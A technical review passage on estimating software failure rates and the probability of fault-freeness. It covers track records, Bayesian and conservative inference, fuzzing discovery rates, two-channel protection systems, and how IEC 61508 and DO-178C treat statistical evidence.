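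These calculations have no sampling error, so they need no confidence level. All the uncertainty about use is in the profile, which somebody has to get by observing use or making assumptions about it. The analysis can also be wrong in ways that the result does not reveal. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and that a product whose proof is wrong could have any failure rate from very low to very high.

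### The track record of a method

Developers often argue that a product will be reliable because they built it with a method that has always worked. Littlewood and Strigini put this argument into numbers. They count a project as a success if its product met its reliability requirement, and treat projects as independent trials with the same unknown probability p of success. An assessor who begins with no opinion about p gives every value between 0 and 1 equal weight. After n successes in n projects, the density of p is (n + 1)pⁿ, and the probability that the next project succeeds is its mean:

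∫ p × (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2), with p running from 0 to 1.

Five successes out of five give 6/7, or 86%, and ten out of ten give 92%. To reach 99%, a company would need 98 successful projects out of 98. Few companies have built that many safety-critical systems by one method, and most methods change over such a long series.

Even a short record of successes is hard to establish, because someone has to know that each earlier product met its required failure rate. If the requirement was 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, checking this would have taken billions of hours of operation for each product. Finishing on time, following the standard and passing reviews don't show that a product met the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini comment that software engineering has a history of strong claims for particular methods with little evidence of this kind.

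The formula also treats the next project as another draw from the same population. Littlewood and Strigini ask how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system. Engineers can compare the application, the team and the tools, but nobody has a way to convert those comparisons into an effect on reliability. For these reasons, Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a development method by itself can support "only modest claims".

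Counting each product as one success discards most of the information in a long operating record. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, therefore built a model in which each product has its own pfd, and the pfds of similar products are drawn from the same unknown distribution. They define two products as similar if an assessor, before seeing either in operation, would have no view on which would be more reliable. Similar products can still have very different pfds.

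In their example, three earlier products have each handled 10 million demands without a failure, and they ask whether a fourth will do the same. For one of the vague priors they tried, the probabilities are as follows.

| Evidence | Probability that the fourth product completes its next 10 million demands without failure |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Perfect records of three earlier products | 75% |
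| 10 million failure-free demands on the fourth product itself | 96% |
| Both | 99% |

Thirty million failure-free demands on similar products are weaker evidence here than 10 million on the product itself. The three records contain plenty of information about three products but only three examples of what the method produces. Littlewood and Wright conjecture that, as the records get longer, the probability for a vague prior tends to a limit that depends only on the number of products. For three products, that limit would be 3/4.

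The earlier products' records are still useful once the fourth product has its own, because they reduce its estimated chance of failing in the next 10 million demands from about 4% to 1%. They add very little for an assessor who was already confident. If the assessor's prior limits the family's average pfd to 0.00001, the probability that the fourth product will complete 10 million demands starts at 96.9%, and the three perfect records raise it only to 97.0%. The assessor would need to justify that prior with something other than the track record.

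Fault removal can inform a failure rate estimate when there are data on earlier products. If a company had measured the pfds of 50 products after a particular kind of inspection, then a 51st product passing the same inspection would be evidence about its pfd. The evidence would come from the 50 measurements, and the inspection would show that they were relevant to the new product.

### Discovery rates in fuzzing

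A fuzzer automatically generates inputs and runs a program on them, usually to find crashes and security vulnerabilities. Fuzzers are meant to help remove faults, and their inputs rarely resemble ordinary use, but researchers have used records of what fuzzers find to estimate the remaining risk.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, took the statistics from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a forest wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet in the collection. A security researcher who has run a fuzzer for a week wants to know how likely the next input is to make the program do something new. The program's "species" might be the paths that inputs take through the code. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a discovery is

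number of species seen exactly once / number of inputs so far.

If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 40 paths have each occurred only once, the estimated probability that the next input will take a new path is 40 / 1,000,000, or 0.00004. This assumes that the inputs came independently from one distribution, so any of them was equally likely to have come last. The last input would have taken a new path only if it was one of the 40 whose path no other input took, so the chance of that was 40 in a million. The next input has almost the same chance of taking a new path.

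An input that triggers an undiscovered bug also counts as a discovery, so the chance of finding a new bug cannot be higher than the chance of finding anything new, and it is often much lower. In experiments by Lee and Böhme on four programs with bugs that a fuzzer could find within a day, the Good-Turing estimate exceeded the chance of finding a bug by average factors of about 120 to 3,600. If none of the million inputs in the example above caused a failure, the rule of three gives a tighter 95% bound of 0.000003. Good-Turing is more useful for judging how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to reach.

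The estimate is too high partly because one input usually covers many pieces of code. In an illustration by Lee and Böhme, the 100th input is the first to enter a long branch of the program, and the number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They propose counting the inputs that covered at least one such block instead. There are three, so the estimate becomes 0.03. On eight widely used programs, the median error of the new estimate was about a fifth of that of the old one.

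Both estimates apply to the fuzzer's input distribution. A fuzzer for an image library may produce millions of slightly damaged files, while the library's users mostly open photographs from their phones. A bug that one fuzzer input in a million triggers might affect one photograph in a hundred, or none. A discovery rate could be turned into a pfd only if the fuzzer sampled from the operational profile, in which case fuzzing would become statistical testing.

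For security, the fuzzer's distribution may matter in itself, because attackers use fuzzers too. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, provided that the attacker's fuzzer is no more efficient than the assessor's and the attacker has similar or smaller resources. This partly answers the objection that security has no natural profile, but it doesn't cover attackers who fall outside those conditions, such as those who read the source code.

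A low probability per input may also give little protection. Böhme uses 10⁻⁸ as an example of a limit a client might demand. He reports that Google's fuzzing service was running about 10 trillion inputs a day, divided roughly equally among some 50 projects. An attacker with one project's share of that capacity could run about 200 billion inputs a day. If the chance of hitting an undiscovered vulnerability were 10⁻⁸ per input, that attacker would expect to hit one about 2,000 times a day.

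Most popular fuzzers also violate the assumption of a fixed distribution. A "greybox" fuzzer keeps every input that reached new code and makes new inputs by altering those. Each discovery changes the distribution of later inputs and can bring the fuzzer closer to code it was unlikely to reach before. The chance of triggering a particular bug may therefore rise during the run, but the Good-Turing estimate is based on inputs drawn from earlier distributions.

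Böhme's first experiments ran a greybox fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and suggested that the estimates were reasonably accurate anyway. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the risk, and that an engineer who relies on them may stop a run that would need to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the permitted risk.

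Estimators designed for greybox fuzzing have not solved the problem. In Lee and Böhme's tests on eight programs, an estimator that uses only the inputs since the fuzzer last added to its collection was typically about 2,600 times too low. Their own estimator was typically about 33 times too high. An overestimate wastes computing time, whereas an underestimate could lead someone to release an unsafe program. Neither estimate is accurate enough to use as a measured rate, even for the fuzzer's own inputs.

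### What analysis has to be joined to

A failure rate is a number of failures per hour, mile or demand. Source code doesn't contain those quantities, so someone has to add them to produce a rate. Bishop and Bloomfield add operating hours to a count of faults, and Boetius and colleagues add a distribution of inputs to an analysis of a network. Littlewood and Wright add the operating records of earlier products, and Böhme uses a sample from the fuzzer's own distribution. The claim by Kläs and colleagues therefore needs to be qualified, because analysis contributes to a failure rate only when someone combines it with exposure, a profile or a track record.

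If a program has no failure region, its pfd is zero however people use it. An assessor can rarely be certain that there is no such region, and to quantify that doubt, the assessor needs a probability that no fault remains.

Analysis can contribute a lot to a failure-rate estimate. In Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, evidence that a program started with at most five faults instead of ten lowers the bound as much as doubling the operating time. If analysis shows that failures can occur only on a rare class of demands, it can also greatly reduce the number of failure-free tests needed to support a target. An assurance case that kept analysis entirely separate from its numerical claim would waste this evidence.

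Assessors can use the same distinction to check a supplier's figures. A supplier who derives a failure rate from static analysis should be able to name the operating hours, the profile or the earlier products behind it. The static analysis findings on the industrial automation modules might have helped to estimate N, but without a value for t, even an exact N would not have bounded the modules' failure rate.

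## Turning analysis into a probability that no fault remains

Reviews, proofs and static analysis can support a probability that a program has no dangerous fault, although they do not show how often a fault activates. A program with a misspelled warning message can still be fault-free in this sense.

Bertolino and Strigini contrast two ways of assessing critical software. "Statistical" assessors run the program under realistic conditions and estimate its failure rate. "Perfectionist" assessors look for convincing signs that the program has no defects, such as good development practice, inspections and formal proofs. In the researchers' admittedly limited experience, people who build or approve life-critical software think like perfectionists. They see an extra verification step as raising the chance that the software has no dangerous defects, rather than as lowering a bound on its failure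 rate. But risk assessments usually require a rate, so people convert one kind of claim into the other without justification.

### A floor under the chance of survival

Let P be the probability of fault-freeness, q the pfd if the program is faulty, and T the number of independent demands in its life. A fault-free program survives all T demands with certainty, and a faulty one survives them with probability (1 − q)ᵀ. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

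chance of no failure in T demands = P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵀ.

As T grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at P. The chance of survival therefore never falls below P, however long the program runs. Bertolino and Strigini show how much this matters by calculating the chance of survival without it, with P at zero:

| System | Demands in its life | q = 10⁻⁹ | q = 10⁻⁷ | q = 10⁻⁵ | q = 10⁻³ |
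|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system, 30 years | 60 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | 0.9994 | 0.94 |
| Airliner type, 400 aircraft for 30 years | 3.6 million | 0.9964 | 0.698 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Car model, 1 million cars for 10 years | 3 billion | 0.05 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

US aviation rules require that catastrophic equipment failures be "not anticipated to occur" during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. If that means the chance of any such failure must be below 10%, a pfd of 10⁻⁷ per flight is too high because it leaves a 30% chance of at least one failure, and the pfd would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A 90% probability of fault-freeness would meet the requirement whatever the value of q. With P at 0.9 and q at 10⁻⁷, the airliner type's chance of no failure rises from 0.698 to 0.97, and the car model's from almost zero to 0.9.

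P also does not depend on how often each kind of demand occurs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that a supplier could therefore keep the same P for a new use as long as the range of demands and the required responses stay the same, a condition that Ariane 5 did not meet.

A high P gives no indication of how badly the program would behave if it did contain a fault. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, takes an assessor who is 90% sure that a system's probability of a mishap is 10⁻⁷ per mission, but allows that it could otherwise be 10⁻². The average is

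0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

which comes almost entirely from the 10% doubt. Making the main claim stricter would hardly change it. Strigini suggests looking for a "backup claim" in the existing safety analysis. If the assessor could show that the probability would be no worse than 10⁻⁴ even if the main claim were wrong, the average would fall to about 10⁻⁵.

### What aircraft certification might achieve

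Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use P to explain how regulators approve software for airliners. Most of the assurance work is examining requirements, specifications and code, and tracing each to the others. Nobody expects this work to reveal faults by that stage, and finding any would make assessors doubt the whole development process. The work doesn't measure how often the software fails either, so its value needs some other explanation.

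The aviation guideline DO-178C sets 71 assurance objectives for the most critical software and 69, 62 and 26 for the next three levels. Rushby and colleagues propose that meeting more objectives gives assessors more confidence that the software is fault-free. If assessors could justify a probability above 0.99 that it is fault-free, the probability of no software-caused catastrophe in the life of the aircraft type would also be above 0.99.

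They call this the first scientific explanation of how software certification in some industries works. It makes sense of a practice that otherwise looks unrelated to its numerical goal, but it is a reconstruction. Bertolino and Strigini had observed that civil aviation requires no estimate of the probability that software will cause such failures, so no certifier has had to state or defend a value for P.

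Regulators and passengers would also want protection in case the software is faulty. An aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while all the aircraft of that type may make 100 million to a billion flights. Rushby and colleagues therefore combine P with the record of failure-free flights, using the method that Strigini and Povyakalo published a year earlier.

### Adding a failure-free record

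A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution for q, and assessors rarely have grounds for one. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software sees few products and may never learn their true pfds.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this problem. Strigini and Povyakalo apply it to the case where an assessor states only P, and look for the least favourable distribution of q.

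Their proof that a worst prior exists begins with any distribution of q for a faulty program. They replace it with the single value of q that gives the same chance of surviving the demands already observed. By Hölder's inequality, this never raises the chance of surviving past and future demands together, so the prediction can only get worse or stay the same. The search therefore comes down to one number. After a demands without failure, the chance of surviving the next b is

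[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵃ⁺ᵇ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵃ],

and the assessor needs the value of q that makes this smallest.

Take P = 0.9, with 1,000 failure-free demands observed and 1,000 to come. Write x for (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, the chance that a faulty program passes the first 1,000. The expression becomes

(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

Its derivative is zero when x² + 18x − 9 = 0, which gives x = √90 − 9 ≈ 0.487. The least favourable q is then about 0.00072, and the chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands is about 0.974.

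| q, if the program is faulty | Chance that a faulty program passes the first 1,000 demands | Chance of surviving the next 1,000 after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.905 | 0.991 |
| 0.00072 | 0.487 | 0.974 |
| 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.999 |

The worst case is a fault that has about an even chance of getting through the test. If q were much larger, the first 1,000 demands would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and if it were much smaller, the fault would probably stay dormant through the next 1,000.

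From prior ignorance, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands after the same record is only one half. Even an assessor who gives fault-freeness no more than a 50% probability gets at least 0.83 by this method. The benefit declines over longer periods:

| Further demands after 1,000 without failure | Worst-case chance of no failure, P = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.974 |
| 5,000 | 0.940 |
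| 100,000 | 0.905 |
| No limit | 0.900 |

When the period ahead is much longer than the test, nearly all the confidence comes from P.

Strigini and Povyakalo warn that an easier assumption, that every q between 0 and 1 is equally likely if the program is faulty, leads to optimistic conclusions. The assumption looks very pessimistic because it means a faulty program would fail on half its demands on average. But a program that bad would fail almost at once, so a short run of successes seems to rule out faults. In the example above, this assumption puts the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands at about 1 in 18,000, compared with about 1 in 38 under the conservative method.

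The worst case also depends on which quantity the assessor wants to bound. Strigini and Povyakalo caution against treating another figure from the same calculation, such as an updated P, as conservative. An assessor who observes another 1,000 successes should keep the original P and recalculate with the longer record. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, report that in the worst case even an infinite number of successful tests does not increase confidence in fault-freeness. This is because a program with a tiny pfd would produce the same record.

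Allowing a prior probability P that there are no faults also prevents the eventual loss of confidence that Salako and Zhao found when an assessor doubts that tests are independent. Confidence keeps rising towards a limit of about P / (P + φ), where φ is the prior probability that test results are positively correlated. With P at 0.9 and φ at 0.05, the limit is about 95%.

A single dangerous failure reduces P to zero. The assessor must then assume the worst case, a very high pfd, and the argument fails. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, because operators usually withdraw a supposedly faultless product when a design fault appears. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) presents a less drastic method, in which the assessor gives probabilities for several ranges of the pfd. Confidence can then grow even if the record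 includes a few failures.

### Extending confidence period by period

According to Rushby and colleagues, before an airliner enters service, a regulator needs to be confident only about, say, the first six months with a small fleet, rather than every flight the type will ever make. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

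Suppose P is 0.99, there have been 1,000 test flights, and the first ten aircraft will make 1,500 flights in six months. The worst-case chance of no failure in those six months is about 99.7%. If there is no failure, the next decision can be based on 2,500 flights.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, developed the idea for autonomous vehicles. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of further operation that meets the required confidence. With P at 0.9 and a required confidence of about 94%, the horizon is five times the operation so far. A fleet of constant size that has run for two months without a mishap could therefore run for another ten months.

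A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. The permitted total is six times the past total, so the fleet reaches it when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. After one year, the horizon is about 1.45 years, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, doubling production after five years shortens the horizon from 7.2 years to 5.8.

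An assessor needs a higher probability P that no fault remains when the decision covers more future operation. For 95% confidence that the next period will be free of failures, P must be about 0.5 if that period has a fifth as much operation as the record so far, 0.82 if it has the same amount, and 0.93 if it has ten times as much.

If P really is 0.9, the chance that the system ever fails is at most 10%, even if a 5% risk is accepted in each of many periods. The 5% figures cannot be added together because each assumes a different worst-case value of q, and the system has only one q. The 10% limit depends entirely on P, and a long series of cautious stages cannot correct a value of P that was too high at the start.

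The method also requires that the product not change and that its use stay stable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists extensions that let evidence from before a change be used after it, including one that combines earlier operation with prior confidence that the product has no faults. These extensions require a justified belief about the effect of the change.

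### A simple channel beside a complex one

P can also help when the main program is too complex to be fault-free. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a protection system in which either of two channels can shut down the plant. Channel A is complex, and assessors estimate its pfd. Channel B is so simple that it may be fault-free. The idea came from Sizewell B, where the primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and the secondary system is hardwired and much simpler.

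The two-channel system can fail only if A fails and B is faulty, because a fault-free B would shut the plant down. The worst assumption about a faulty B is that it fails whenever A does. Hence

pfd of the system ≤ pfd of A × probability that B is faulty.

If A has a pfd of 0.001 and B has a 1% probability of being faulty, the system's pfd is at most 0.00001.

Littlewood and Rushby assume that, for given values of the two probabilities, whether the next demand makes A fail is independent of whether B contains a fault. This is a weaker assumption than that two faulty channels fail independently of each other. It is reasonable because B either has a fault or doesn't once its developers have built it, and the plant produces the demand later by an unrelated process.

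However, an assessor does not know the two values, and uncertainty about one may be linked to uncertainty about the other, for example because the same misunderstanding of the plant could have made both channels worse. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that A's pfd is 0.0001 and B's probability of being faulty is 0.001, and a 10% chance that both are a hundred times higher. The averages are 0.00109 and 0.0109, and their product is about 0.000012. The correct average of the product is about 0.0001, over eight times as high. Littlewood and Povyakalo later derived bounds that do not require the assessor to describe this link, but they are more pessimistic.

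Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement that B be completely fault-free. They call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its pfd is below some very small number ε. The bound then becomes

ε × (probability that B is quasi-perfect) + (pfd of A) × (probability that it is not).

With the same 0.001 and 1%, an ε of 0.000001 raises the bound only from 0.00001 to about 0.000011. With an ε of 0.0001, the bound rises to about 0.00011, so "quasi-perfect" has to mean a pfd well below the system's target.

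Extreme targets are hard to meet even with the two-channel result. To claim 10⁻⁷ for a system whose main channel is at 10⁻³, an assessor would have to be 99.99% sure that the simple channel has no fault.

### Where does P come from?

Bertolino and Strigini describe two situations in which a P above 90% is plausible. In the first, the program is very simple, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and its developers have put great effort into checking it. In the second, the claim covers only one kind of misbehaviour, such as deadlock, and a formal proof excludes it. Few people would claim so high a P for a word processor or a telephone exchange.

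A correct proof can rest on a wrong specification. If the boiler controller's specification contained the same wrong comparison as its code, a proof would confirm that the code met the specification. Littlewood and Rushby attribute a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in sensor data. A proof that the code implemented that algorithm correctly would not have prevented the accident.

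P therefore has to account for doubts about the requirements, the proof, the compiler and the hardware model. If an assessor allows 5% for a wrong specification and 1% for an unsound proof, P is at least 94%, provided there are no other doubts. Checking the proof more carefully could not raise P above 95%. Whole safety assessments can also be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

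Statistics could help quantify such doubts. Suppose a program contains ten faults before verification, and verification removes each with 99% probability, independently of the others. The chance that none remains is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If each fault has only a 90% chance of removal, the chance that none remains falls to about 35%. This calculation needs no operational profile, but it does need a removal rate measured on earlier programs. Independence is also doubtful, because a fault that one reviewer misses may be hard for everyone to see.

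A company could instead count how many of its similar programs turned out to be fault-free, but no record of use can establish that any of them is, because a fault can stay dormant for years. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest claiming only that past products have very low pfds, and applying that claim to the new one. This avoids false certainty but removes the permanent lower bound on reliability. Bishop and colleagues note that if the assumed pfd is 0.001, the predicted pfd stays at 0.001 even after a billion demands without a mishap, unless other evidence justifies a lower starting value.

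In 1998 Bertolino and Strigini wrote that nobody was collecting the statistics needed, even for the kinds of software where P might be high. Fifteen years later, Strigini and Povyakalo still described evidence on how well development methods work as "not widely available". They thought companies with good internal records might be the first able to use the approach.

Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways to get initial values for aviation. Researchers could ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a particular group of objectives might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. They could also count how many such systems had been in use without a failure of that kind. The team acknowledges that both methods have weaknesses. Certifiers seldom learn whether their judgements were right, and a system with a clean service record may still contain dormant faults. The team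 also planned to ask certifiers whether the resulting model was plausible. Agreement would show that the model fits how certifiers think, but not that the values of P are correct.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the claim

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter way of building assurance cases, which could also help assessors justify P. Each step should be deductive wherever possible, so that the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one. Developers should also search for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument, and record how they dealt with each. For example, engineers may have checked a test oracle only against an earlier version of the system. The case is ready when nobody can find a credible doubt that would change its conclusion and the team has consciously accepted the doubts that remain.

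They judge evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure of this is

[p(e | c) − p(e | not c)] / [p(e | c) + p(e | not c)],

where p(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true. Suppose the claim is that a program is fault-free, and a static analyser gives a clean report on every fault-free program and on 80% of faulty ones. The measure is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. A clean report would raise an assessor's P from 50% to only 56%. If just 5% of faulty programs got a clean report, the measure would be 0.90, and P would rise to 95%. The size of the effect depends on how often faulty programs pass, and the report does not contain that figure.

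If an argument is fully deductive and its claims are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of confidence in the claims. Twenty claims at 99% each give about 82%, so a long argument may support only a moderate P even when every step is strong. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers. They cite a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases, all of which could produce implausible results. Assurance 2.0 can help find reasons why P might be too high, but it doesn't supply the missing statistics.

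### Why most learned components do not qualify

Bishop and colleagues do not think a zero pfd is generally plausible for the control functions of autonomous vehicles, which are complex and rely heavily on machine learning. Many learned components are already known to have a nonzero pfd. The component that detects stop signs, for example, has a target of 0.002 for unflagged misses because its developers expect some. Once they observe one, P is zero for that version.

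Proof could support a high probability that no fault remains only if the network is small and developers can state and verify its required output over the whole input range. A network that recognises stop signs does not meet these conditions. If a model failed before retraining, that failure is still a reason to doubt that the retrained model is faultless.

An assessor can hold a prior about a learned component's failure rate without claiming that the rate might be zero. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, uses statements such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001. According to Bishop and colleagues, a prior of this type could reduce the fatality-free miles needed to show that the cars match human drivers from 275 million to 69 million. But the assessor would already have to be 90% sure that the cars were 100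 times safer than the target, and it is hard to see what evidence short of extensive driving could support that.

A conventional safety monitor beside the learned component might be simple enough to be fault-free. Bishop and colleagues think this is plausible for a self-driving crane in a factory or truck in a mine, which does a limited task in a controlled place. The two-channel result could then apply, with the learned component as the channel that sometimes fails. On public roads, they see no simple rule for recognising every dangerous situation and always responding safely. A monitor that brakes correctly for every fixed obstacle may be fault-free for that task but give no protection against a cyclist who swerves into the car's path.

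## How safety standards weigh the two kinds of evidence

Safety standards usually set a numerical target for a function and list activities for its software developers, but few of those activities measure whether the software meets the target. The reason is partly historical, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions that the Bureau of Indian Standards published unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Before safety functions were computerized, engineers worried mainly about random hardware failures. Once software was involved, their attention shifted to systematic failures, but the numerical targets remained.

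### The levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has a pfd range for functions that rarely have to act, and a range of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act often or continuously. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces these ranges and the failure-free history that Annex D lists for existing software. The figures at 95% confidence are as follows.

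| Level | pfd | Dangerous failures per hour | Demands without failure | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300,000 | 3 billion |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30,000 | 300 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300 | 3 million |

The last two columns correspond to the lowest pfd in each range. By the rule of three, 300,000 failure-free demands support a pfd of 10⁻⁵, the lowest in SIL 4. The 30,000 listed for SIL 3 would support 10⁻⁴, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, object to the two-sided ranges because a user wants to know only that the pfd is below some value.

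Developers of new software mostly follow prescribed methods. The standard also recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for validation at SIL 4, where such testing is hardest. According to another part of the standard, very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Bertolino and Strigini wrote in 1998 that a 1995 version of the standard gave statistical evidence "a very marginal role".

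### Reading a failure rate off a level

Bertolino and Strigini call it "unjustifiable" for developers to enter a SIL 3 figure in the risk assessment as the software's pfd because they followed the SIL 3 prescriptions. The SIL 3 range is a target for the function, and compliance shows only that the developers carried out the activities listed for that target. Products of the same process may also differ widely in how often they fail.

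Measured pfds for many earlier SIL 3 products could justify the step, but nearly all of those products meeting the target might still not be enough. Suppose 19 out of 20 have a pfd of 0.0001 and the twentieth has 0.02. The average is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0011,

which is outside the SIL 3 range. An assessor who cannot tell which kind of product the new one is should expect it to fail on about 1 demand in 900.

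Bertolino and Strigini think such prescriptions make sense if the people who write them expect a product to have a good chance of being fault-free. In that case, compliance supports a probability that the product has no faults, not a probability of failure on demand between 0.0001 and 0.001.

### Airliners without a software failure rate

DO-178C, the aviation guideline, assigns no failure rate to software, even at Level A, the strictest level, which has 71 objectives. It states that meeting a level does not imply a failure rate, so safety assessors cannot use software levels as they use hardware failure rates.

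The guideline also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as a program's structure or the rate at which testers detect defects, on the grounds that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Daniels and Tudor cite DO-178C as a standard that rejects statistical techniques for software, but the passages they quote concern levels and development data. Their opponents don't think a failure rate can be derived from those either. Running a program on demands sampled from use is a different method.

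The guideline's defenders point to its record. Daniels and Tudor report that since 1992, when the guideline's predecessor DO-178B appeared, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software built to either version failed to implement its requirements correctly. They note that the world fleet had grown to 27,012 jets. They also describe accidents in which the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway after its ground spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late, because a requirement allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the software correctly implemented a requirement that caused full nose-down trim after a sensor failure.

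If a failure means dangerously wrong behaviour, these accidents count as software failures, and the record is worse than it sounds, though still very good. In a 2015 message to a system safety mailing list, Littlewood inferred from accident statistics that critical computers on aircraft such as the A320 had a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour over hundreds of millions of hours. He doubted that anyone could demonstrate such a low rate for a new system before certification.

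The European aviation regulator, EASA, does not rely on compliance alone either. Daniels and Tudor report that it will not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared error that disables all the flight controls. It has promoted software from separate teams as a further protection, although the draft document setting out this position was never formally issued. The best numerical support Daniels and Tudor cite for this approach is a 1997 analysis by Hatton. Using the Knight and Leveson data, he calculated that majority voting among three versions was on average five to nine times better than a single version. Daniels and Tudor want more such studies before anyone relies on the figure.

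### The dispute over software failure rates

Daniels and Tudor think that statistical methods for software generally produce too much confidence. They mainly criticize the Bernoulli process, the model behind the failure-free formula, which assumes that every run has the same probability of failure and that no run affects another. They argue that most software violates these assumptions because it keeps internal state. In one example, a program counts its runs in a 16-bit counter and fails when the counter returns to zero after 65,535. A tester could see 65,535 successful runs and feel sure of the program, but the next run would fail.

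The 95% bound after those successes would be about 0.000046 per run. If the program recovers and the cycle repeats, it fails once in 65,536 runs, a rate of 0.000015 per run. The bound is then correct for the long-run average but not for the next run, which is certain to fail.

In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies that Daniels and Tudor never define what counts as one trial. A trial needs a known starting state, an input and an outcome, and its result must not depend on earlier trials. If the system resets its memory before each trial, the counter always starts from zero. Without a reset, the runs are not Bernoulli trials, and an assessor should not use the formula. Littlewood and Strigini add that a large literature offers more general models, and that their 1997 guidelines explained how to treat internal state.

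Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. It starts running on 1 March 2016 and completes 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. For a single copy, the record supports a bound of only about 0.000085 failures per hour, or one failure in 11,700 hours, which the single failure does not contradict. If 1,000 copies ran over the same four years, the formula would give a bound of 0.000000085 per hour from their 35 million failure-free hours. That is low enough for SIL 3, yet all 1,000 copies would then fail on the same day. Their hours were not independent, because every copy ran through the same dates.

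Littlewood and Strigini call leaving out the leap day "a textbook mistake", since a proper sample would include all the dates on which the software will run. Ladkin agrees that a program's behaviour on past dates is little evidence of how it will handle future ones. He says that assessors usually try to separate the part of the program that depends on the date, examine it by static analysis, and use statistics for the rest.

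That works only if the assessor knows that the date is an input. Daniels and Tudor's strongest point is that programs depend on their surroundings in ways that are very difficult to list completely. Ladkin himself adds a ship's radar to the examples of software with a hidden dependence on satellite navigation signals. He regards such dependencies as a practical problem that every evaluation must address. He also notes that they undermine much more than statistics, and a proof that assumes the wrong inputs would be no more reliable.

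Daniels and Tudor also object that a million copies running for an hour each provide no evidence about a copy that runs for two hours. Ladkin sees no relevant difference between a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies. He is right if every trial starts from the same state and later use consists of trials of the same length. But Daniels and Tudor are right if the software will run for months without a restart, because one-hour runs would never reveal a fault that takes a week of running to cause a failure.

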